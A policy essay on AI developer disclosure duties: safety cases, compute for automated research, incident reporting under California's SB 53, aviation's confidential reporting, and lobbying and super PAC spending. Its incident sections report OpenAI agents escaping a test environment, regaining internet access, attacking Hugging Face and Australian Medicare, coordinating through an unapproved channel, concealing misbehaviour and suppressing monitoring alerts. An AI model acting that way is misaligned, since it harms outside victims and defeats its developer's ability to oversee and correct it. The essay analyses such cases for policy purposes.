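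Deciding which changes are significant is difficult. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) that developers report whenever a change invalidates their safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A large jump in capability would require a full report, while a quarter without such a change would require only a short confirmation. The developer would still judge whether its own argument had failed, and Charnock and colleagues concede that frequent triggers could lead to rushed reports.

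They also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. This seems too optimistic. The record can expose a false report only if someone learns what happened. For an internal model, that usually takes an employee who speaks up or an evaluator with the kind of access METR had at four companies for a risk report in early 2026.

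### Computing power for automated research

Under some proposals, developers would report how much computing power they give to AI systems that do AI research. These proposals stem from a fear of recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better successor and progress becomes too fast for people to check. Sarma and colleagues found that no developer systematically reports how much of its research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-run experiments, or how many of its improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

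The best guess in METR's study was that about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up came from using AI in its research, and Rodriguez reports that METR ruled out additional computing power as the cause. But Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic's progress is driven by even faster growth in its spending on computing power. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. If the company regularly reported how much computing power it had and what it used it for, they could test at least the sceptics' explanation.

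California's plan of November 2026 would require companies to tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The state would also get the power to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could not enforce a cap on computing power without these figures, so the reporting duty would be needed even if they never published them.

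Wiblin, who supports the plan, warns that companies could get around it by relabelling their research. Suppose a developer uses 5% of its computing power to run AI research agents, 25% for experiments those agents design, and 40% to train a new model with code the agents wrote. It could report 5%, 30% or 70% as automated research, depending on the definition. The narrowest definition leaves out most of what the agents influence, while the broadest would include nearly all modern AI development. A law would need to set one definition for all companies, and officials would probably learn more from changes in the figure than from its level.

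Even a well-defined figure would not measure human control. One company could spend half its computing power on automated experiments and have experts check every result, while another could spend a tenth and check nothing. *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in charge of AI development. But it warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, although researchers have done this for a long time. Companies that report computing power should therefore also answer Charnock and colleagues' question about human review.

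Publishing the figures could also make competition worse, because a developer that saw a rival move much of its computing power into automated research might feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the numbers only to regulators, or to outside evaluators bound to secrecy, when publication might intensify a race. Their four priorities also leave out computing power.

But developers already publish information that could have the same effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also says that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, up 62% in a month. Anthropic said in a filing for its planned IPO that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically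 accelerated progress due to AI. Rivals have read all this, so a yearly, industry-wide public figure would probably not alarm them much. A sudden shift at one named company is more likely to set off a reaction, which is a good reason to give the quarterly figures to regulators first.

OpenAI goes further and says developers should be required to publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. But it chose its own indicators, and they don't include the share of its computing power that goes to automated research.

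California's legislators would have to act quickly for the reports to be useful. Wiblin says an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, but he thinks full recursive self-improvement could become possible as early as the summer of 2027. That forecast is at the early end and may well be wrong. An urgency bill could take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the plan's standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown powers, but according to Wiblin he did not mention the cap.

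## Reporting incidents

Legislators also require companies to report individual incidents, because quarterly summaries arrive too late when a model has already escaped its developer's control. This requirement works only if someone notices the incident, the developer accepts that the law covers it, and the agency that receives the report uses it. All three conditions were in doubt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

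### How the attack came to light

California's later lawsuit alleges that OpenAI missed several warnings. As Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) summarises it, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about agents searching for vulnerabilities in their test environment. OpenAI took the searches for part of the test, which was meant to measure hacking skills, and let it continue. After an outage on July 4, the company repaired the system and resumed testing three days later. By July 9 the agents had regained internet access. About 700 of them carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over the following week.

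Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI's technical report dates its discovery to July 20. The company announced the incident on July 21, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), and published the technical report on August 26. Its announcement therefore came about a day after it identified its agents, but 24 days after the first alert.

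Outsiders found other cases. According to Willison (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its sites and found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

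SB 53 does little to improve detection. A large developer must describe how it identifies incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard for monitoring. The reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so poor monitoring gives a company more time to report. OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company has asked the state to require developers to monitor for attacks on third parties while training and testing their models.

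The EU's Code of Practice already asks for more than SB 53. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, signatories must monitor news reports, research and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report problems. In late 2025 the institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although several published reports on misuse by customers. Only three of 13 companies in a study by Stanford researchers regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

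### Whether the attack qualified

California's SB 53 requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which it defines in four parts, according to the text in AGORA. The first covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". The state alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Even if they could have reached model weights that way, nobody has reported an injury.

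The second part is "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." SB 53's list of dangerous events includes an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control, but the law also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, such a risk materialises when harm on that scale occurs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks on repairs. That is serious but far below $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that any harm counts if the same kind of event might have ended in catastrophe. This reading would cover the attack but make the injury requirements in the rest of the definition largely pointless.

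The attack would clearly have qualified under the third part, "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", if death or bodily injury were not required. Legislators added that requirement late. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes it to new amendments, and an analysis by the California Legislature says the amendments reduced some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

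Only the fourth part can be met without harm. It covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The conduct must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company and escape.

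The dispute would be about whether the agents deceived OpenAI, their developer. Agents can get past a control by finding a hole in a network, without deceiving anyone, and OpenAI said its agents used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, not against OpenAI itself. But the agents coordinated through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and according to the complaint, OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors. If investigators could tie that concealment to the July attack, OpenAI would have had a duty to report the attack.

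A company lawyer could therefore make a respectable case for not reporting an event that OpenAI called "an unprecedented cyber incident". A later OpenAI disclosure fits the definition better because it concerns agents in internal use rather than in an evaluation. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that such agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would still have to show deception and increased catastrophic risk.

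It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face attack anyway, because a blog post does not count as one and California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) keeps these reports confidential.

### Deadlines

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an authority suited to the event, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, that authority need not be Cal OES, although *California's SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the 24-hour deadline as a shortening of the 15-day window.

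The urgent rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of an incident. If a model escaped and began interfering with a hospital's equipment, the clause on loss of control would not require a warning until somebody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. When Governor Hochul signed it, her office said this period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If so, a slow internal inquiry would delay the report.

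The EU Code sets reporting deadlines by the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, probably because a breach can spread while the company investigates.

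| Rules | First report due | Recipient | Deadline if the Hugging Face attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Cal OES | August 4 |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | July 25, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

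OpenAI's announcement on July 21 came before all of these dates and would have met the 48-hour limit that Newsom has since proposed. But if the alert on June 27 counted as discovery, California's 15 days ended on July 12, before Hugging Face had announced anything. In this case, the number of days matters less than how much a company must know before it has "discovered" an incident, which SB 53 does not specify.

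### What Cal OES does with a report

A report to Cal OES can be very short. The agency's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. Signatories to the EU Code must explain the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the corrective measures. They then update the authorities every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

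Updates matter because a company's first account is often incomplete. OpenAI said the July attack did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. A company's response can also change quickly. On September 25, after an agent escaped during training, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. California alleges that the pause lasted only five days.

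Members of the public can also file reports through the online portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report of the attack. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. That priority is odd, because victims have been better than developers at noticing some of these incidents.

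After its review, Cal OES may pass a report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 doesn't require the office to investigate, reply to the company or warn anyone else.

Like the quarterly summaries, incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Legislators argued that releasing the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This argument is convincing while a weakness remains unfixed, but the exemption has no end date.

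The public will instead have to rely on a yearly summary. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to keep in such a small industry, since a line about agents attacking a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI. If Cal OES removes every such detail, readers may get little more than a count. That count could be close to zero for 2026, despite the escapes, because three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm.

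### The Australian Medicare intrusion

OpenAI's agents also intruded on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California's complaint describes access in June to non-public data from Australian government websites. The complaint also describes access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

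SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia. An intrusion that exposes health records without injuring anyone falls outside most of the law's definition of a reportable incident. Even if the intrusion had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to California, not the victim, and the list of bodies to which Cal OES may forward reports does not include foreign governments. When an AI agent opens an agency's records, the agency needs to know which ones so that it can fix the weakness and warn the people affected. It would gain more from a duty to notify victims than from a shorter deadline for reporting to California. OpenAI says it has notified the organisations affected by its agents, but SB 53 did not require this.

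### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the same two claims. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that its testing endangered the public.

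SB 53 could still matter to the case, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta may have found it easier to argue that OpenAI broke its public assurances than that the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident.

By Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The gap between the two figures is not a count of SB 53 violations, since OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of the incidents.

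OpenAI's cooperation is also in dispute. Bonta's office served a subpoena on September 30. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed, without the documents the state wanted. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the state dismissing the company's responses as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

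OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The problem is wider, as he said; Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI had disclosed so few of its own incidents. In a framework published in September, it had promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

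No court has ruled on the allegations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, although misleading statements could add many more violations. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more. It wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a court order changing how the company tests models.

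### Why companies stay silent

An incident report can lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and questions from regulators, while an incident that nobody else notices may cost the company nothing. Suppose that disclosing an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business and legal fees. If the developer stays silent and outsiders expose the incident later, it loses $60 million and pays a $1 million fine. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below

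20 / (60 + 1) ≈ 33%.

Raising the fine to $10 million lowers this cut-off only to 29%, while halving the cost of disclosure lowers it to 16%. These numbers are invented, but when most of the cost comes from customers and courts, protecting companies that report can do more to encourage reporting than a larger fine. Better detection by outsiders would also help, because it raises the chance of exposure.

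A company may also fail to report an incident because each employee sees only a small part of it, or because it looks like a normal test result. The staff who reviewed the June alert may have mistaken it for one in good faith. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, which would keep some incidents from reaching the people who file reports.

### How aviation gets people to report

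American aviation has separate reporting systems for accidents and for mistakes that could have led to one. Aircraft operators must immediately report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report lesser errors and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976.

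A crash in December 1974 showed why such a system was needed. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided a similar crash weeks before, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first collected reports of such near misses itself. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports.

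NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes call its author for details. They then remove identifying information, add selected reports to a public database and send out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it waives the fine or licence suspension for a person who reported to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve an accident or a crime, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the person's record.

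The system has received more than two million reports. Because filing is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often mistakes happen, but the reports can reveal hazards that nobody would otherwise have described.

AI developers have a limited version of this exchange. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement could help one company warn another, something United failed to do with TWA. But the Future of Life Institute found that details of how the companies use it were unclear, and no neutral body collects the reports, as NASA does in aviation.

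### Immunity and the wish to punish

Copying ASRS would be difficult. NASA can protect a pilot's identity by removing the name from a report, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but removing a company's name will not hide which company was involved when only a few could have caused the incident. Protection would therefore have to come mainly from limits on how officials may use a report. SB 53 sets no such limits. It keeps incident reports from journalists, but the Attorney General can obtain them, and the law does not bar their use as evidence against the company that filed them.

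The lawsuit gives other developers a reason to be careful about what they admit. In a public statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a figure that came from OpenAI. A lawyer at a rival company might now advise keeping any list of incidents short or not making one.

Bonta argues that users and outside platforms should not bear the costs of containing attacks, and that the people behind a new technology are not "above the law". If reporting an incident brought full immunity, a company could keep running dangerous tests and avoid penalties by reporting each incident. A large developer also needs less protection than a pilot, who may lose a career over one mistake.

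Aviation's conditions for immunity are a reasonable compromise. They would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because it harmed an outside company, much as an accident would. If the state's account is right, OpenAI also chose to resume testing in an environment it knew to be flawed, which is hard to call inadvertent. Any immunity should leave victims free to sue.

The alert on June 27 is a much better candidate for protection. Nobody has alleged any damage to Hugging Face by then, and an engineer who doubted that the behaviour was part of the test could have reported it in confidence. Under aviation's ten-day limit, the engineer would have had until July 7 to file the report. OpenAI resumed testing that day, and the agents were back on the internet two days later.

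## Disclosure of lobbying and political spending

AI companies also try to influence the officials who decide what they must report. Lobbying and campaign-finance laws, most of them decades old, require companies in every industry to disclose some of this activity. Unlike the other disclosures that legislators ask of AI developers, these carry almost no security risk. An attacker learns nothing about a model's safeguards from the fact that OpenAI spent $1.53 million on lobbying in one quarter. However, disclosure raises concerns about donors' privacy and free speech, and there are many legal ways to keep a payment out of public records.

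### What lobbying reports leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to report to Congress every quarter. Each report gives the amount spent, the lobbyists' names, the issues and bills they worked on, and the chambers of Congress and federal agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to name the officials its lobbyists met or disclose what the lobbyists asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill doesn't show whether the company supported it.

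OpenAI's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2026 lists copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and AI safety oversight, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. A reader can't tell from it whether OpenAI wanted stricter or looser oversight. Anthropic's report lists AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, export controls in the AI Overwatch Act and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, also without giving the company's position on any of them.

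The act also misses some of the most influential people. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of their working time over three months. A company therefore doesn't have to list a chief executive who spends two days a quarter persuading senators.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
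| Nvidia | $4.95 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | Under $4 million | $1.97 million |

Most of these figures come from federal filings compiled by Issue One, a political reform group, in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The 2025 figure for Anthropic is an upper limit. Axios reported in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) that the company spent less in all of 2025 than in the first half of 2026. It spent no more than $1.97 million in either quarter of that half.

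In the third quarter, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

Even these totals are hard to compare. A company may count its spending under the act's definition of lobbying, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, or under the tax code's, as Nvidia does. The tax code's definition also covers lobbying of state legislatures and appeals to the public, so some of Nvidia's $2.15 million may not have gone to federal lobbying. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a third-quarter total of $7.5 million for the three companies, but their own reports add up to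 only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods, but these cannot explain why the total exceeds the sum of the three companies' reports. The higher figure may count some fees twice, because outside lobbying firms report them separately and the companies' reports should already include them.

Lobbying filings do not include the filers' positions, so people make claims about those positions that the filings cannot support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but Anthropic, which outspent OpenAI, had publicly supported SB 53. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group, makes a more specific claim, listing Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies pushing Congress to override state AI laws, but it did not learn this from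 a lobbying report either.

California's rules also don't require companies to disclose their position on each bill or how much they spent lobbying on it. Companies that hire lobbyists in Sacramento report their payments every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, so a company that worked on SB 53 and 30 other bills reports one total. Legislative committees do publish the names of groups that write in to support or oppose a bill.

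The European Union runs a Transparency Register for its main institutions. Companies join because senior officials generally won't meet unregistered lobbyists. An entry gives the company's yearly lobbying costs as a broad range, the EU laws it tries to influence and the associations it belongs to. The Commission also publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. Europeans can therefore see who met whom, which Americans mostly can't, but their spending figures are much less precise. Officials can remove a company from the register for giving false information but cannot fine it.

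### Who wanted what from SB 53

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 "was weakened after tech industry lobbying". Anyone can compare versions of the bill to confirm that it was weakened, but the text does not show who asked for the cuts to audits and penalties. That information comes from journalists and from letters, such as one in which three trade groups asked for amendments.

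Sources outside the lobbying reports also describe OpenAI's role. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025. In a public letter to Governor Newsom that August, OpenAI warned about the cost of state rules for small developers: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

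On August 21, 2026, a month after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its global affairs team asked in a LinkedIn post for SB 53 to be strengthened with mandatory monitoring and stricter cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that imposed similar costs and delays on its rivals would therefore benefit OpenAI, though the rule might also prevent another attack.

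A state lobbying report could have confirmed that OpenAI paid people to lobby on SB 53, but it would have looked much the same whether they were trying to weaken the bill or strengthen it. The public knows about OpenAI's change of position only because the company chose to publish both positions. Its lobbyists could have said something different in private meetings.

### The money in the 2026 elections

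A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. It must file reports of its donors and payments with the Federal Election Commission. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures that Stan (2026) cites in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

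| Network | Main known backers | Side | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | $27.4 million in primaries, about $10 million in the general election |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards | Roughly $23 million in primaries |
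| Guardrails Alliance | Not established | State safeguards, and opposition to the AI industry's candidates | More than $1.3 million on two House races |
| Meta's committees | Meta | State politicians friendly to the AI industry | $65 million planned |

The figures for Guardrails Alliance and for Leading the Future's primaries come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a combined total of $50.7 million for the two largest networks. Subtracting Leading the Future's primaries figure from that total leaves roughly $23 million for Public First. Meta's $65 million is a planned amount that company representatives described to the New York Times in February, not a record of what Meta spent. Meta's committees concentrate on state races, so their reports are spread across state agencies.

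Both of the largest networks spent heavily for or against legislators who wrote disclosure laws. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the act. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53.

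Campaign reports identify the person or company that gave the money, but they may not show whose interests the money served. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, lists $12.5 million each from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife to Leading the Future by late April, and nothing from OpenAI itself. The company could therefore ask California for a stronger law while its president helped fund a campaign to override state laws. The filings don't show whether OpenAI had any part in his decision.

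Disclosure of donors' names can also come after the election. Super PACs must report large purchases of election advertising within a day or two, but one that raised money after October 14 did not have to name the donors until December 3, a month after the vote. In the last weeks of the campaign, a new super PAC called Building the Future joined Leading the Future's Republican arm in spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Voters did not necessarily know whose money was paying for the advertising.

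### Following a dollar to an advertisement

If Greg Brockman gives money to Leading the Future, FEC records show his donation and any transfer of it to Think Big, the group's Democratic arm. But once Think Big pays Lantern Production Consultants, a company registered in Delaware in October 2025 with a mail centre in Nevada as its address, the records don't show where the money goes next. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint to the FEC says that Lantern received 96.8% of the $6.7 million Think Big had spent and has no website or other apparent clients. The Republican arm, American Mission, paid about 94% of its spending to another company registered on the same day as Lantern.

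In this example, the public can identify the donor but not the businesses that make and place the advertisement. Their names matter because a firm that also works for the candidate could help the two sides coordinate illegally. By late October the network had paid more than $30 million to new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

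Committees don't usually have to list the subcontractors of a genuine contractor. The Campaign Legal Center, in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, argues that this exemption does not cover payments through a shell company. The dispute therefore depends on whether Lantern is a real business. In May the FEC could not decide that, because it had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open investigations or impose penalties, as NOTUS reported.

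A dollar that starts with a developer and passes through a trade association or a nonprofit loses its origin much earlier:

1. The developer pays the dollar as dues or a donation. It can usually keep the payment private.
2. The association adds it to money from other members. Its yearly tax return shows its total income, but the public copy doesn't have to name donors. *The dollar's origin disappears here.*
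3. The association gives the dollar to a super PAC, which names the association as the donor.
4. The super PAC buys an advertisement. A viewer who looks up its donors finds the association and not the developer.

The association can disclose even less by skipping the super PAC. If it buys an advertisement that urges viewers to ask Congress for a single national AI law and mentions no candidate, it generally doesn't have to report the spending to the FEC. The 1995 act's definition of lobbying also excludes appeals to the public. The association's tax return for 2026 may not become public until November 2027.

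Both sides of the AI debate use nonprofits. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, is reportedly spending large undisclosed sums to promote the industry, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money isn't used for elections. Anthropic announced the gift and the condition voluntarily. The condition restricts the nonprofit less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money can cover costs such as rent and free up other donors' money for elections.

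### Whether disclosure has changed political conduct

The Lobbying Disclosure Act was never meant to reduce lobbying, which is legal, and disclosure has not made AI companies spend less on it. The Project On Government Oversight estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Stricter rules may have led some lobbyists not to register. Congress tightened the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 2007, and the number of registered lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 that year to about 12,000 in the mid-2010s, according to the research group OpenSecrets. The political scientist Timothy LaPira estimated in 2013 that Washington had about one unregistered lobbyist for each registered one. The new rules don't explain all of the decline, because President Obama's 2009 restrictions on hiring registered lobbyists gave people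 another reason to leave the register.

The evidence on disclosing campaign donors is more encouraging. In an experiment published in 2013, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group was less effective when people learned who had paid for it. Voters may have reacted similarly to the AI super PACs in 2026. By late October the super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into competitive general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Bores said the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

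Leading the Future gave a different reason for its retreat, saying that spending on primaries was more effective. Most Republicans who received AI money lost, but so did many other Republicans, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* found voters angry about living costs and the war in Iran. Disclosure let opponents and journalists connect candidates to AI investors, but nobody can say how many votes that changed. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028.

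### Proposals to fill the gaps

The simplest reform would require companies to state whether they support each bill, oppose it or want it changed. Colorado and Iowa already require lobbyists to declare positions, so the paperwork is manageable. A company could still conceal its aims by declaring that it is "seeking amendments", which could mean correcting a date or removing the audits. Some reformers would also make companies publish any draft amendments they give to legislators. Under that rule, Californians could have seen which company, if any, wrote the cuts to SB 53, although lobbyists could avoid disclosure by making their suggestions orally.

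Companies could also disclose how much of their trade-association dues pays for lobbying. Associations generally have to calculate this share already, because American companies can't deduct it from their taxable income, so publishing it would add little expense. The figure would not show whether a company agreed with what the association did, but a developer that supported a bill while its association lobbied against it would at least have to explain the difference.

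Tracing donations through nonprofits would help most with money whose donors are hidden. Under a law that Arizona's voters approved in 2022, groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign must identify the original source of contributions above $5,000, however many organisations the money has passed through. In Congress, the DISCLOSE Act would require nonprofits that spend heavily on elections to name their large donors, but Republican senators have blocked versions of it since 2010. The Democrats' new Senate majority may still lack the 60 votes needed to overcome such a block. Neither measure would cover an advertisement that merely praised AI.

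Shareholders can propose resolutions asking a listed company to publish its political spending and trade association dues, even if Congress hasn't required disclosure. These resolutions usually don't bind the company, and the founders of Meta and Alphabet control enough votes to defeat them. They also aren't yet an option at OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no public shareholders.

### Donors' privacy and the Constitution

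The US Supreme Court has been more willing to uphold campaign disclosure rules than most limits on political money. In *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed companies to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules. The majority reasoned that voters and shareholders could respond sensibly to corporate political speech if they knew who was behind it.

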